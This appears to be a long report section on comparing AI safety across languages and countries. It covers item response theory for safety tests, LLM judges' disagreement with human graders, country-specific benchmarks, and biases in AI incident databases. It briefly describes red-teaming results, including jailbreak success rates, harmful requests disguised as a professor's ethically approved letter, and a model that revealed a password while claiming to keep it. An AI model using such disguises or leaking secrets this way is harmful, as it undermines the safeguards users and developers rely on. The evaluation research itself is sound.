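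Evidence from ability tests casts doubt on this assumption. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave 102 language models a set of 250 mathematics problems in 11 languages, and 103 models a test of general knowledge in seven languages. They fitted the item parameters separately in each language and checked whether the items ranked in the same order across languages. They measured agreement with Kendall's W, which equals 1 if all the rankings are identical. If the rankings are unrelated, its expected value is 1 divided by the number of languages, which is 0.09 for 11 languages.

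For difficulty on the mathematics test, W was 0.54, which corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.50 between pairs of languages. Problems that are hard in German thus tend to be hard in Thai, with many exceptions. For discrimination, W was only 0.19 and the average correlation was 0.10, so it is hard to predict from the German results which problems best separate strong models from weak ones in Thai.

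Low agreement between languages could mean that the estimates of discrimination are imprecise. To check, Dhar and colleagues randomly split the models into two halves and estimated discrimination from each half within the same language. The two sets of estimates had an average correlation of 0.61, which is far from perfect but much higher than the 0.10 between languages, so most of the disagreement is probably real.

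The difficulty of test items also varied too much between languages for simple comparisons. After adjusting for each language's overall difficulty, Dhar and colleagues found that 48 per cent of the mathematics problems were significantly harder or easier than in English. The share ranged from 34 to 63 per cent between languages. For the general knowledge test it averaged 32 per cent, but it was 69 per cent in Swahili. Scalar invariance therefore fails for many items. Researchers can fix this by retranslating or dropping those items, provided that enough sound anchor items remain.

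Unequal discrimination is harder to correct because no single value of τ works for every model. Suppose that the prompt in the earlier example has no gap of its own in Swahili (τ = 0), but that its α is 1 there instead of 2. The model with a θ of 1 then gives an unsafe answer 33 per cent of the time. An analyst who assumes that α is still 2 will wrongly infer a τ of 0.35. She would infer a τ of 0.85 for a safer model with a θ of 2, and a τ of −0.15 for a less safe one with a θ of 0. The prompt would therefore seem harder in Swahili than in English for some models and easier for others.

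Measures of progress are distorted too, just as the quick takedown of a picture seemed less effective in the country where the question had a lower weight. If safety training raises θ from 1 to 2 in both languages, the English unsafe rate falls from 12 to 2 per cent, but the Swahili rate falls only from 33 to 15 per cent. A developer might wrongly conclude that the training had partly failed for Swahili speakers.

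Dhar and colleagues studied mathematics and general knowledge, not safety, and only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters. Discrimination, or how well a prompt separates models, may be more stable across languages for harmful requests or for larger models. But Zhang and colleagues found signs that it also varied for their own prompts. On average, a separate check for unequal discrimination flagged the anchors, the prompts they had selected for stability, in three of the nine other languages, and the rejected candidates in between five and six.

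Estimating a separate α for each language would avoid the assumption, but it requires many different models. Dhar and colleagues had 102, while the 61 configurations in the safety study come from only 16 models. Researchers with fewer models can more reliably compare the safety of different models in one language than the safety of one model in different languages. Within a language, every model gets the same translated prompts, so much of the effect of a bad translation is common to all of them. Zhang and colleagues also found that, within each language, ranking the configurations by their simple unsafe rates gave nearly the same order as ranking them by the safety levels from the equation.

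## Judging answers and testing for local harms

Unsafe rates can also differ between languages because of how the answers are graded and which harms the prompts cover. A judge may make more mistakes in Japanese than in English, and a list of harms written in the United States may leave out the ones that matter most in Korea.

### A joint test in ten languages

Public bodies from eight countries and the European Union, most of them AI safety institutes, ran a joint test in the months before February 2025 of how well a language model can judge answers in different languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*. The teams translated English prompts into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu. The full set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent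 crime and jailbreaking, here meaning attempts to make a model ignore its instructions. For some languages, the teams used only part of the set.

Two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and then people who knew the language did the same. Where the model and the people disagreed, the published rates follow the human verdict. On average, 85.1 per cent of one model's answers and 73.7 per cent of the other's were acceptable (the paper doesn't identify which model is which). Rates in the other languages were mostly a little lower than in English, but never more than about 10 to 15 points lower.

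Jailbreaking was the weakest area. Attacks on one model succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese, against 26.3 per cent in English. On privacy, however, English was 8 to 14 points worse than the best of the other languages.

The judge and the human graders disagreed on 18.9 per cent of cases in Japanese, 15.0 in Telugu, 10.6 in Mandarin, 8.9 in Farsi, 8.3 in French and 6.7 in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, they disagreed on at most 5 per cent. These figures seem to include disagreements about refusals as well as harm. In French, for example, the two agreed on acceptability in 97 per cent of cases and disagreed about refusals in about 8 per cent.

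The Japanese team published the full counts for 400 of its prompts.

| Verdict on the Japanese answers | First model, people | First model, judge | Second model, people | Second model, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 152 | 67 | 224 | 150 |
| Acceptable, not a refusal | 167 | 292 | 146 | 239 |
| Unacceptable | 81 | 41 | 30 | 11 |

The judge never rejected an answer that the people had accepted, but it caught only 41 of the first model's 81 unacceptable answers and 11 of the second's 30. If it misses fewer in English, a model equally unsafe in both languages will look safer in Japanese. This kind of error could help explain why Zhang and colleagues found some models least safe in English, although they checked their judge against human graders.

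Refusal rates are also hard to compare. The judge found fewer than half of the first model's refusals in Japanese, and in Farsi it missed them unless they came at the start of the answer. In Swahili it counted many more refusals than the people did, so no single correction would fix all three languages.

Disagreements most often arose when an answer opened with a warning and then gave harmful help. One user asked whether he could run a DNA test on a named man's lock of hair. The model mentioned legal considerations and explained what such a test needs, and the judge accepted the answer because it was factual and carried a warning. In a French test, a model replied that it could not reveal the password but that it was not "Delta012". That was the password, but the judge concluded that the model had kept the secret. The judge also gave different verdicts on the Farsi and English versions of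 a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The gunslinger had an Afghan name in the Farsi version and a Western name in the English one.

The human verdicts have weaknesses too. One person graded all the Farsi answers. The Japanese graders could see which model had written an answer and what the judge had decided, which may have pulled their verdicts towards the judge's and hidden some disagreement. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed, and some changed their minds when they graded the same answer again.

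Some answers weren't in the language being tested. One model answered half of the Cantonese prompts entirely in English and 42 per cent entirely in Mandarin, so its Cantonese score mostly reflects how it behaves in English and Mandarin.

Vij and colleagues recommend adapting prompts to each culture instead of translating them literally, and trying several judges, prompt languages and wordings. They recommend sending borderline answers to people, using more than two labels, hiding the judge's verdict from the graders, having graders check one another and running each test several times. Comparing languages also requires knowing which way the judge errs in each, because a disagreement rate of 10 per cent could mean that the judge misses unsafe answers, rejects safe ones or does both.

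### How LLM judges do elsewhere

In the joint test, the models' answers differed between languages, so an answer may have been harder to grade in Japanese because of its content rather than its language. To keep the content the same, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had one model write answers in English and machine-translated them into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu. They then gave every version to six judges.

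Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between the judges, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for the agreement expected by chance. When the judges rated whether answers about violence, crime and similar subjects were safe, alpha was about 0.60 in English, French and Arabic, 0.56 in Farsi, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. Each language had only 56 answers, so part of the difference may be due to chance. Machine translation may also have made the Hindi and Telugu answers harder to grade.

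For 300 answers that gave advice in regulated fields such as finance or made automated decisions, alpha was about zero in every language, even though the judges' verdicts matched roughly three-quarters of the time. Most judges rated nearly all of these answers safe, but Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of them unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. The judges applied different definitions of safety, so better translation would not make them agree.

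The choice of judge can change how languages rank on safety. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) compares the verdicts of GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5 on one model's answers to the MultiJail prompts. GPT-4o judged 9 answers unsafe in English, 34 in Korean and 39 in Bengali, while Claude Haiku 4.5 judged 8, 49 and 44 unsafe. The model therefore looks safer in Korean than in Bengali when GPT-4o is the judge, and less safe when Claude Haiku 4.5 is. Both judges put English at the safe end of the ranking and Swahili far out at the unsafe end.

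The Swahili rate also depends on whether researchers count invalid answers, meaning those that make no sense. GPT-4o marked 129 answers unsafe and 94 invalid. The unsafe rate is 41 per cent if the total includes the invalid answers and 59 per cent if it doesn't. The English rate is 3 per cent either way.

Other checks are more encouraging. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) reports that people agreed with the judge on more than 92 per cent of 1,280 answers, averaged over ten languages. *To Lie or Not to Lie* (2026), a study of misinformation, found agreement above 85 per cent in most languages but notably lower and more variable agreement in Igbo. An average over ten languages can hide low agreement in one of them. High agreement is also easy to reach when most answers are safe. For the second model's Japanese answers, the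 judge and the people agreed about acceptability 95 per cent of the time, yet the judge missed almost two-thirds of the unacceptable ones.

*Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test by Fu and Liu of five judges on general grading in 25 languages. The average kappa, which like alpha allows for chance, was about 0.3, and agreement was worse in low-resource languages. Training a judge on many languages did not solve the problem. An earlier study cited in *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found a kappa of 0.49 between people and a judge when the judge picked the better of two answers, and 0.31 when it scored answers one at a time, as safety tests usually require.

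Developers sometimes adapt the judging to each language. *Command A* (2025), a technical report on a language model, gives safety rates for nine languages and says that using the same prompts allows direct comparisons. The judge read either the original answers or English translations, depending on which had worked better for that language in trials. This should reduce the judge's errors in each language, but it doesn't make them equal across languages.

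### When people disagree about what is harmful

Human graders are the usual standard for a judge, but they often disagree with one another. For *PolyGuard* (2025), a tool for filtering harmful text, three people per language labelled each of 50 texts as harmful or safe, in 16 languages. Agreement among the three (alpha) averaged only 0.46. Their majority verdicts on the English originals and on the translations agreed much better, at 0.94. Because the same people labelled both versions, this suggests that the translations kept the meaning of the texts, but it doesn't show that people in two countries would reach the same verdict.

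Annotators disagree mostly about borderline cases. The Southeast Asian annotators of *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) mostly agreed about which texts were safe and which were harmful, but agreed much less about a middle category, "sensitive". They also agreed less about models' answers than about the prompts. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) looked at the 50 most disputed answers to Arabic prompts. Some of these answers got both the lowest and the highest mark on a five-point scale. Sometimes one annotator considered a refusal evasive and another did not. In a few cases, an annotator had mistakenly given a mark that contradicted the reason written beside it.

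*Jiang and colleagues* showed that countries rank harms differently, so some of the disagreement between graders in different countries probably reflects real differences in views. Disagreement can also come from the law. The prompts in the joint test used the Cantonese of Hong Kong, but a Canadian team graded the answers by the law and customs that apply to Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. T. S. Eliot's copyright expired in Canada in 2016, so a prompt about copying *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright infringement.

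Other differences arise because graders interpret similar answers differently. When asked how an agent might disable copyright enforcement, a model gave similar answers in English and French. The English grader thought the answer too vague to help anyone, while the French grader thought it gave usable instructions. Even so, Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80 per cent of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers.

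Majority voting can make small differences look large. If two of three graders in one country reject an answer and one of three in another does, the answer counts as unsafe in the first country and safe in the second, though only one grader's vote differs. *PluriHarms* (2026) describes a growing body of work that treats such disagreement as information about people's values rather than noise. Under that approach, researchers would publish the share of graders in each country who rejected an answer, so readers could see whether countries with different majority verdicts differ widely or only slightly.

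### Tests written country by country

Even a perfect judge would grade only the answers to the prompts in the test. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* reviews 37 tests and datasets published between 2019 and 2026, and finds that they often rely on translated English prompts and seldom use locally grounded categories of harm. Translated prompts may make models look safer than they are. Gaikwad used machine-translated prompts and regards the resulting rates of unsafe answers as a lower bound. Gaikwad cites work by Abdullahi and colleagues, who found that safety filters designed mainly for English became much less accurate on prompts fully adapted to African languages.

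*XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is a test built separately for ten countries, each with one language. It covers the same five broad categories of harm in every country, from criminal activities to political misinformation. Half of the 50 subcategories, such as online drug trafficking, are the same everywhere, and the other half are local. One of the Korean subcategories is fraud involving *jeonse*, a system in which tenants pay a large lump-sum deposit instead of monthly rent.

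A language model with web search proposed the local subcategories, another model checked them, and two native speakers chose the best. The same models and native speakers produced three harmful requests per subcategory. An attacking model then disguised each request in three ways, for example as a letter from a professor with ethics approval. This gave 450 prompts per country.

A second part of the test contains 100 everyday requests per country, each with a hidden cultural mistake. In one Turkish request, the user plans to throw away bread, which many people in Türkiye consider disrespectful. A model passes if it notices the problem. The table shows averages for ten leading models, along with their scores on a general knowledge test in the same language.

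| Country and language | Disguised requests that succeeded | Cultural mistakes noticed | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates, Arabic | 57.0% | 44.1% | 84.7% |
| South Korea, Korean | 52.8% | 59.8% | 84.4% |
| Spain, Spanish | 48.3% | 47.2% | 87.7% |
| Japan, Japanese | 47.9% | 51.5% | 85.8% |
| Germany, German | 43.9% | 51.6% | 86.2% |
| France, French | 43.6% | 46.1% | 86.0% |
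| India, Hindi | 42.2% | 37.7% | 84.9% |
| Türkiye, Turkish | 39.1% | 38.5% | 84.5% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 38.7% | 52.9% | 85.3% |
| United States, English | 34.5% | 69.5% | 89.2% |

The differences between models are far larger than those between countries. The disguised requests succeeded 2.8 per cent of the time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 98.8 per cent with Mistral Large 3.

Across the 100 combinations of model and language, higher general knowledge went with fewer successful attacks (a correlation of −0.47) and more cultural mistakes noticed (0.84), but the correlations fell to −0.03 and 0.23 when Choi and colleagues removed each model's average and each language's average. They did this because strong models tend to do better at everything, which would produce such correlations even if language made no difference. The adjusted correlations measure whether a model that knows unusually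 little in Turkish, compared with its own knowledge in other languages and other models' knowledge in Turkish, is also unusually unsafe in Turkish.

General ability in a language therefore does little to explain why a particular model is less safe in that language. Removing the averages also removes any effect a language has on all models alike, and ten languages with knowledge scores between 84 and 89 per cent are too few and too similar to test for such an effect. Turkish and Korean have almost identical knowledge scores, but attacks succeeded much more often in Korean.

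Choi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of a country from that of its language, since each country has only one. They also asked the cultural questions for seven countries in English. Models showed slightly more cultural awareness in the local language for Spain, France and Germany, and slightly more in English for South Korea, Japan, India and Türkiye. The largest gap between languages was 6.3 points, compared with 32 points between the United States and India, so most of the variation in cultural awareness probably comes from the content of the questions. They did not run this check for the harmful requests.

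The way they chose the attacks may also make countries harder to compare. They kept a disguise only if it had fooled one of three trial models. In a country where those models were hard to fool, the attacker may have needed a cleverer disguise, so the prompts there could be harder for every model tested later to resist. Judging adds some uncertainty too. The judge agreed with native speakers on 82.9 per cent of a sample of answers to the harmful requests, but that figure pools seven countries and excludes France, Indonesia and Türkiye.

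Attacks in the local subcategories succeeded only slightly more often than in the shared ones (45.3 against 44.2 per cent). But the prompts in the shared subcategories were local too. A telephone scam, for example, would involve a local bank. The small difference therefore doesn't show that local harms add little. Because no two countries had the same prompts, the shared subcategories also can't be used to compare countries on one scale.

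### Two other designs

*LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) combines 45,000 translated, adapted and native texts in 12 languages. Adapting a prompt means changing its setting as well as its words, so that it describes an equivalent harm in the new place. In samples of 500 prompts per language, plain machine translation produced errors in 71 per cent of the Bengali prompts and 36 per cent of the Malay ones. After a language model had checked and refined its own translations, human inspectors found errors in 12 per cent of the Bengali prompts and 3 per cent of the Malay ones.

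Scores on this test run from 0 to 100, and higher scores mean a more vulnerable model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 33.6 in Thai and 30.2 in Hungarian. Uniformly harder Hungarian texts can't explain why these gaps run in opposite directions, because both models faced the same texts within each language. Some texts differ between languages, and the Hungarian ones could be harder, so comparing two models' gaps is safer than comparing either model's scores across languages.

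*AIR-BENCH Live* uses the same prompts in English, Japanese and two other languages, and takes its list of 335 risks from laws and official policies. The 21 newest risks come from 31 policy clauses, of which 17 are American, six are Chinese and none are Japanese. So a model can be tested in Japanese on harms that other governments chose. One group of risks, on disrupting social order, is marked as unique to China. A model that refuses requests in this group scores as safer in all four languages, although people in some countries would call the refusal censorship.

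### Linking common and local prompts

Researchers can compare languages by using the same prompts in each, after checking the translations, but these prompts miss harms that the original list left out. Local prompts catch those harms, but if 40 per cent of answers to Korean prompts and 30 per cent of answers to Turkish ones are harmful, that might only mean that the Korean prompts were harder. A mixed test would include both kinds and use the shared prompts as anchors for comparing languages.

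Suppose a model answers 100 common prompts and 100 local ones in each of two countries. It gives unsafe answers to 12 per cent of the common prompts in both Korean and Turkish, to 27 per cent of the local Korean prompts and to 50 per cent of the local Turkish ones. In a simple version of item response theory, in which all prompts of one kind are equally hard,

P(unsafe) = 1 / (1 + exp(safety − difficulty))

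A rate of 12 per cent means the model's safety exceeds the difficulty of the prompts by 2 units. The gap is 1 unit at 27 per cent and zero at 50 per cent. If the common prompts are equally hard in both languages, the model is equally safe in both, and the local Turkish prompts are 1 unit harder than the local Korean ones.

The common prompts can't show why the first model fails more often on the local Turkish prompts than on the Korean ones. The Turkish team may have written trickier prompts, or models may have learned less about Turkish harms. Either way, the test can now compare models. A second model that also fails on 12 per cent of the common prompts should fail on about 27 per cent of the local Korean prompts and 50 per cent of the Turkish ones. If it fails on 27 per cent of the Korean prompts and 73 per cent of the Turkish ones, it has a weakness with Turkish harms that the first model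 lacks. Failure rates on the local prompts alone wouldn't show whether the second model was less safe in general or only on the local harms.

Testing the local prompts in English too would help separate the effects of language from those of content. If a model helps with a Turkish fraud when asked in Turkish but refuses when asked in English, the problem is the language or the translation rather than a lack of information about the fraud.

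The weak point of this method is its anchors, the common prompts. If translation made all of them easier to refuse in Turkish, the model would look safer there than it is, and the local Turkish prompts would look harder than they are. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, anchor selection worked badly when the bias ran in one direction. A hundred common prompts is also a small sample. If the answers in the two languages were independent and both true rates were 12 per cent, chance alone could produce a gap of up to about 9 points between the measured rates.

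The common prompts can come from outside the United States. *IndicSafe* (2026) translated prompts about South Asian culture into 12 Indic languages, giving them a shared set closer to their speakers' lives. A global test could take some common prompts from each participating country and drop those that make no sense elsewhere. Fraud by a caller who pretends to be a relative would probably remain in the common set, and *jeonse* fraud would stay on the Korean list.

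## Incident counts and global risk monitoring

Incident databases record real cases of AI harm from many countries and grow every day. This makes them more current than surveys, and more direct evidence of harm than safety tests, which show only what a model might do. But a case enters a database only after someone has noticed it, blamed AI for it and written about it, and countries differ at each of these steps.

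### How the databases find cases

The OECD's monitor is the largest of the three main databases. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes an almost fully automatic process. A news service called Event Registry scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those that report the same event. Language models sort the events tagged with AI terms into incidents, hazards (events that could have led to harm) and unrelated events. Another model reads three articles about each event and fills in the country, the type of harm and its severity. About 1,000 events go in each day, and the OECD gives two figures for how many come out, around 10 and around 30.

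The AI Incident Database had received 5,866 submissions by this spring, 84 per cent of them from 123 named contributors (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*). Human editors then apply written rules (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). An incident must involve a specific event and harm that probably would not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors add later articles or lawsuits about the same event to the existing record.

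The third database, AIAAIC, began in 2019 as one person's private project. It covers incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation, according to the OECD's *AIAAIC Repository*.

Incident databases use such different methods that their totals differ widely. When Mengesha and colleagues checked, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents, while the OECD's monitor held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. The OECD's count itself mixes two methods, because the OECD introduced its language models in November 2024 and is still reclassifying older cases.

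### Press, language and law

Mengesha and colleagues describe the route into a database as a funnel. Someone must detect the harm, recognise it as an AI failure and record it. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's definition. The share of harms that end up in the database is the product of the shares that pass each step. If cases in one country are three times as likely as cases in another to pass each of three steps, the first country's count will be 27 times as high for the same amount of harm. In surveys, even a twofold difference in disclosure is a serious problem.

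Language affects which AI incidents get recorded. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) says that the media reports submitted to the AI Incident Database are almost exclusively in English, and that submitters send in only a very small fraction of the incidents the media cover. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), an analysis of 1,901 incidents, says that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies.

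Between February and April 2026, the database's editor looked specifically for missed cases in Balkan and other south-eastern European news. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the 109 records added in those months include four Croatian ones about fake videos of public figures, the oldest from 2023, as well as records from Albania, Kosovo and Bulgaria. By my count of the list, these four countries supplied nine of the 22 new records on scams that used synthetic media. Croatia's total for 2023 and 2024 therefore rose in 2026 because the editor had searched its press, and nobody has done the same for most of the world's languages.

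The amount and subject of news coverage also vary by country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) compared articles on AI risks in six countries. Its samples contain 7,983 articles from the United States, 1,255 from India and 206 from South Africa. India has about four times as many people as the United States, so the American sample has roughly 25 times as many articles per person. The samples don't cover all of either country's press, but a gap that wide would affect any database built on news.

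News outlets also cover some harms more readily than others. Raza (2026) argues in *The Deepfakes We Missed* that a single manipulated video of a head of state brings international reporting, while voice-clone fraud and fake nudes made by classmates get little coverage per case. A country with many political deepfakes and few private ones could therefore have more recorded incidents than a country with mostly private ones.

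A country's laws affect its incident count because court cases and regulators' decisions make news. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's monitor for American cases of chatbots and self-harm, the matches included lawsuits, reports of self-harm and general articles about how chatbots respond. Where families can't sue a chatbot company, or can't afford to, there will be fewer articles about lawsuits. Reporting rules also differ between countries. *Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) found that India had no general AI law and no clear plan for one, and that its cybersecurity and data protection rules left significant gaps on AI.

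Some incidents are not tied to a single country. A table of AIAAIC incidents in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) lists 26 under "USA; Global" and 21 under "Global", together about 5 per cent of the total. A harmful answer from a chatbot used everywhere is hard to place, but anyone who ranks countries has to assign it to one or leave it out.

### A study of 1,331 incidents involving children

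In October 2026 a team mostly from the University of Texas published *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the largest study so far of AI incidents that affect children. It covers 1,331 cases, of which 1,143 came from the OECD's monitor, 141 from AIAAIC and 47 from the AI Incident Database. Two people coded each case for the type of harm and what had gone wrong. Sexualisation and sexual exploitation accounted for 447 cases, about a third of the total. Failures in how people or institutions used a system (779 cases) were more common than failures of the model itself (196).

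Jiao and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their figures. Their sources are mostly English-language news, legal and regulatory reporting. They did not code the country of each case, so they can't say how the cases are distributed across countries, and they write that their figures "should not be read as global". Journalists, litigants, regulators or platforms described every case, so none is in a child's own words. Harms that build up slowly and privately, such as dependence on a chatbot, rarely produce an event to report.

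The surveys give some idea of how much the incident counts miss. UNICEF estimates that 1.1 million children in nine countries had sexual images of them made with AI in a single year, while the 447 cases cover the whole world over more than a decade. Part of the difference arises because one incident can have many victims. Raza, for example, treats the 2024 school deepfakes in South Korea as a single incident, though they involved more than 500 schools and thousands of victims. Even so, no plausible number of victims per record would make the two figures agree.

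Recorded cases also rose steeply after 2022. Some of that rise is surely real, since image generators became widely available. But 86 per cent of the cases come from a source that changed how it classified them in 2024, close to the peak.

### What the law requires companies to report

Official reports could avoid the dependence on newspapers. The EU's AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, to report serious incidents to national authorities. Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office instead. A serious incident involves death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or "serious harm to property or the environment" (quoted in *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases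 in critical digital infrastructure*, 2025). This list resembles the OECD's but sets a higher threshold and leaves out harm to communities. According to Mengesha and colleagues, nobody has a mandate to combine the two sets of reports or to publish them.

California's law and New York's RAISE Act are narrower. They apply to a handful of companies that develop frontier models, and cover only catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Neither requires incident reports to be made public. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines as 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, where the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. A similar law in Illinois takes effect the same day. In May 2026 Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required or encouraged reporting of AI incidents.

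The OECD's common reporting form is voluntary and meant to complement such laws. Perset and colleagues list its seven mandatory fields as the title, description, the AI system's role, the submitter, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The country and the date are optional. A report can therefore be complete under the OECD's rules without enough information to assign it to a country or a year, the minimum that any comparison needs. Perset and colleagues allow other bodies that adopt the form to make more fields mandatory.

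### The same events under different rules

Suppose that five things happen in one country in one year:

- A boy uses a nudification app on pictures of 20 classmates. Newspapers report it in March and his trial in September.
- A caller with a cloned voice persuades a woman to transfer her savings, but a bank clerk stops the payment. A newspaper reports it.
- Researchers announce that a hospital's triage system could be tricked into sending heart patients home. It has not happened to anyone.
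- A university's admissions system unlawfully marks down disabled applicants. The provider finds out, but the press doesn't.
- A survey finds that 30,000 adults lost money to deepfake advertisements, and newspapers report the result.

The table gives the number of incidents under each set of rules, assuming that the triage and admissions systems are the only high-risk ones.

| Event | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | EU serious incidents | California or New York |
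|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake nudes of classmates | 1 | 1 or 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Voice-clone fraud, stopped | 1 | 0 (hazard) | 0 | 0 |
| Flaw in triage system | 0 (issue) | 0 (hazard) | 0 | 0 |
| Unlawful admissions scores | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Survey of fraud victims | 0 (issue) | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 | 0 |

Atherton and McGregor count a harm that an outsider narrowly prevents as an incident, and their example is almost identical to the case of the bank clerk. The OECD would call it a hazard. The boy's case may be counted twice in the OECD's monitor, which collects articles for only four days after an event. The OECD accepts that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. The survey describes a pattern rather than an event, so the editors of the AI Incident Database would file it as an "issue", but Mengesha and colleagues found that such reports do appear in the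 OECD's monitor as incidents.

None of these totals comes near the 30,020 people harmed in the two events with the most victims. Each rule suits a purpose, so none is wrong. An authority that has to investigate every report will want a high threshold, and an engineer looking for new kinds of failure will want near misses counted too. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found no consensus on the meaning of "incident" as of July 2025.

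### When a count rises

Comparing a country with its own past should remove some of these problems. Mengesha and colleagues argue that stable biases cancel out between two periods if the method stays the same. They tested their approach on conversations in which American users sought support about suicide or self-harm and a chatbot encouraged either one or failed to discourage it.

A search of the AI Incident Database found 2 matching records for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The OECD's monitor had 8 matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the researchers removed duplicates and general articles from the OECD's matches, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The count therefore rose threefold, sixfold or nearly tenfold, depending on the source and whether the matches were cleaned.

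They then estimated the number of conversations from figures published by OpenAI and data on how many people use chatbots. Harmful conversations rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million, while all conversations on the subject rose from 4 million to 12 million. More people were harmed, or at least got a bad answer, even though the share of conversations that went badly fell from 60 to 33 per cent. An incident count could not have shown that fall, because it leaves out the total number of conversations.

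The estimate is rough because it applies one company's figures to all chatbots and assumes that the same 0.15 per cent of users raised the subject each week in both years. Mengesha and colleagues gave only a 59 per cent probability that this harm belongs in their "mitigating" category, meaning wider exposure but less harm per use. They concluded that the public data could not support any classification of deepfake scams.

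The bias in incident counts is also unlikely to be stable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes two opposing effects on the AI Incident Database. People submit more incidents as AI attracts more attention, but each incident becomes less newsworthy as AI becomes routine. The second effect is probably much larger, according to the paper. The OECD team reported this year that the number of incidents in its monitor had risen while their rate relative to all AI news events stayed stable. This could mean that harm has grown in step with the use of AI, or only that journalists write more about AI. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) accordingly reports its results as shares of coverage for 14 themes, which is a sound way to describe the news but gives little evidence of whether any harm is growing.

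Surveys have a similar problem when victims become more willing to talk. Suppose that somebody makes fake sexual images of 2 per cent of a country's adults every year. In the first survey, 30 per cent of them say so:

2% × 0.3 = 0.6%

Over the next two years, schools and television programmes explain that this is a crime and where to get help. In the second survey, 60 per cent of victims say so:

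2% × 0.6 = 1.2%

The reported rate has doubled although the harm has not changed. If the campaign had also cut the harm by a third, to 1.33 per cent, the reported rate would still have risen to 0.8 per cent, so a successful policy would appear to have failed.

A bigger sample makes this problem worse. With 1,000 people in each survey, the number who say yes would rise from about 6 to 12, which might be chance. With 10,000, it would rise from about 60 to 120, which is very unlikely to be chance, so an analyst would be more confident in the wrong conclusion. The analyst needs an estimate of disclosure in both years.

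### What each claim requires

| Claim | What has to be true | What incident counts can add |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is growing in one country | Same questions, method and population each time, and disclosure that is steady or measured | A hint about where to look |
| It is more common in country A than in B | A gap too wide for chance, false reports or differences in disclosure to explain | Almost nothing |
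| It affects 4 per cent of people in A | Good estimates of disclosure and false reports in A | A minimum number of cases |
| It affects 50 million people worldwide | Sound levels for all the large countries, or good reasons for the figures assumed where nobody asked | A minimum number of cases |

Even a minimum needs care, since the databases record allegations and the OECD's monitor contains duplicates.

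World totals are the hardest to estimate because data are usually missing for most of the world. Suppose surveys cover countries with 30 per cent of the world's internet users and find an average rate of 2 per cent, after all corrections. If the rate elsewhere could be anything from 0.5 to 4 per cent, the world rate is between 0.95 and 3.4 per cent. A survey in India or China would narrow that range, while better surveys in the countries already covered would barely change it.

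### A monitoring programme built for comparison

A programme to support these claims would start with a short set of core questions that describe acts, cover the past 12 months and mention AI only in a follow-up. Every country would ask them in the same order and, as far as possible, by the same method. Each country would add a local module, which it would publish but not compare with others. Countries could use incident databases to help write these modules. The Balkan records, for example, include many fake advertisements in which a well-known local doctor recommends a cream or a pill, which a general question about investment scams would miss.

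The countries would also need shared anchors, such as vignettes in surveys and common prompts in tests of AI models. The programme would publish every translation with the translators' notes.

Disclosure checks would be the most expensive part. The simplest check has a random half of the sample answer privately and the other half answer an interviewer, then compares the results. It doesn't work for rare harms. If 1 per cent of 2,000 people report a sexual deepfake, each half contains only about ten reports, too few to compare. Researchers could run the check on a broader question, such as whether anyone has taken, altered or shared a sexual image of the respondent. If 12 per cent say yes in private and 8 per cent to an interviewer, 1,000 people in each half are enough to show that the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Researchers would have to assume that the same ratio applies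 to deepfakes, but that is a better assumption than equal disclosure everywhere.

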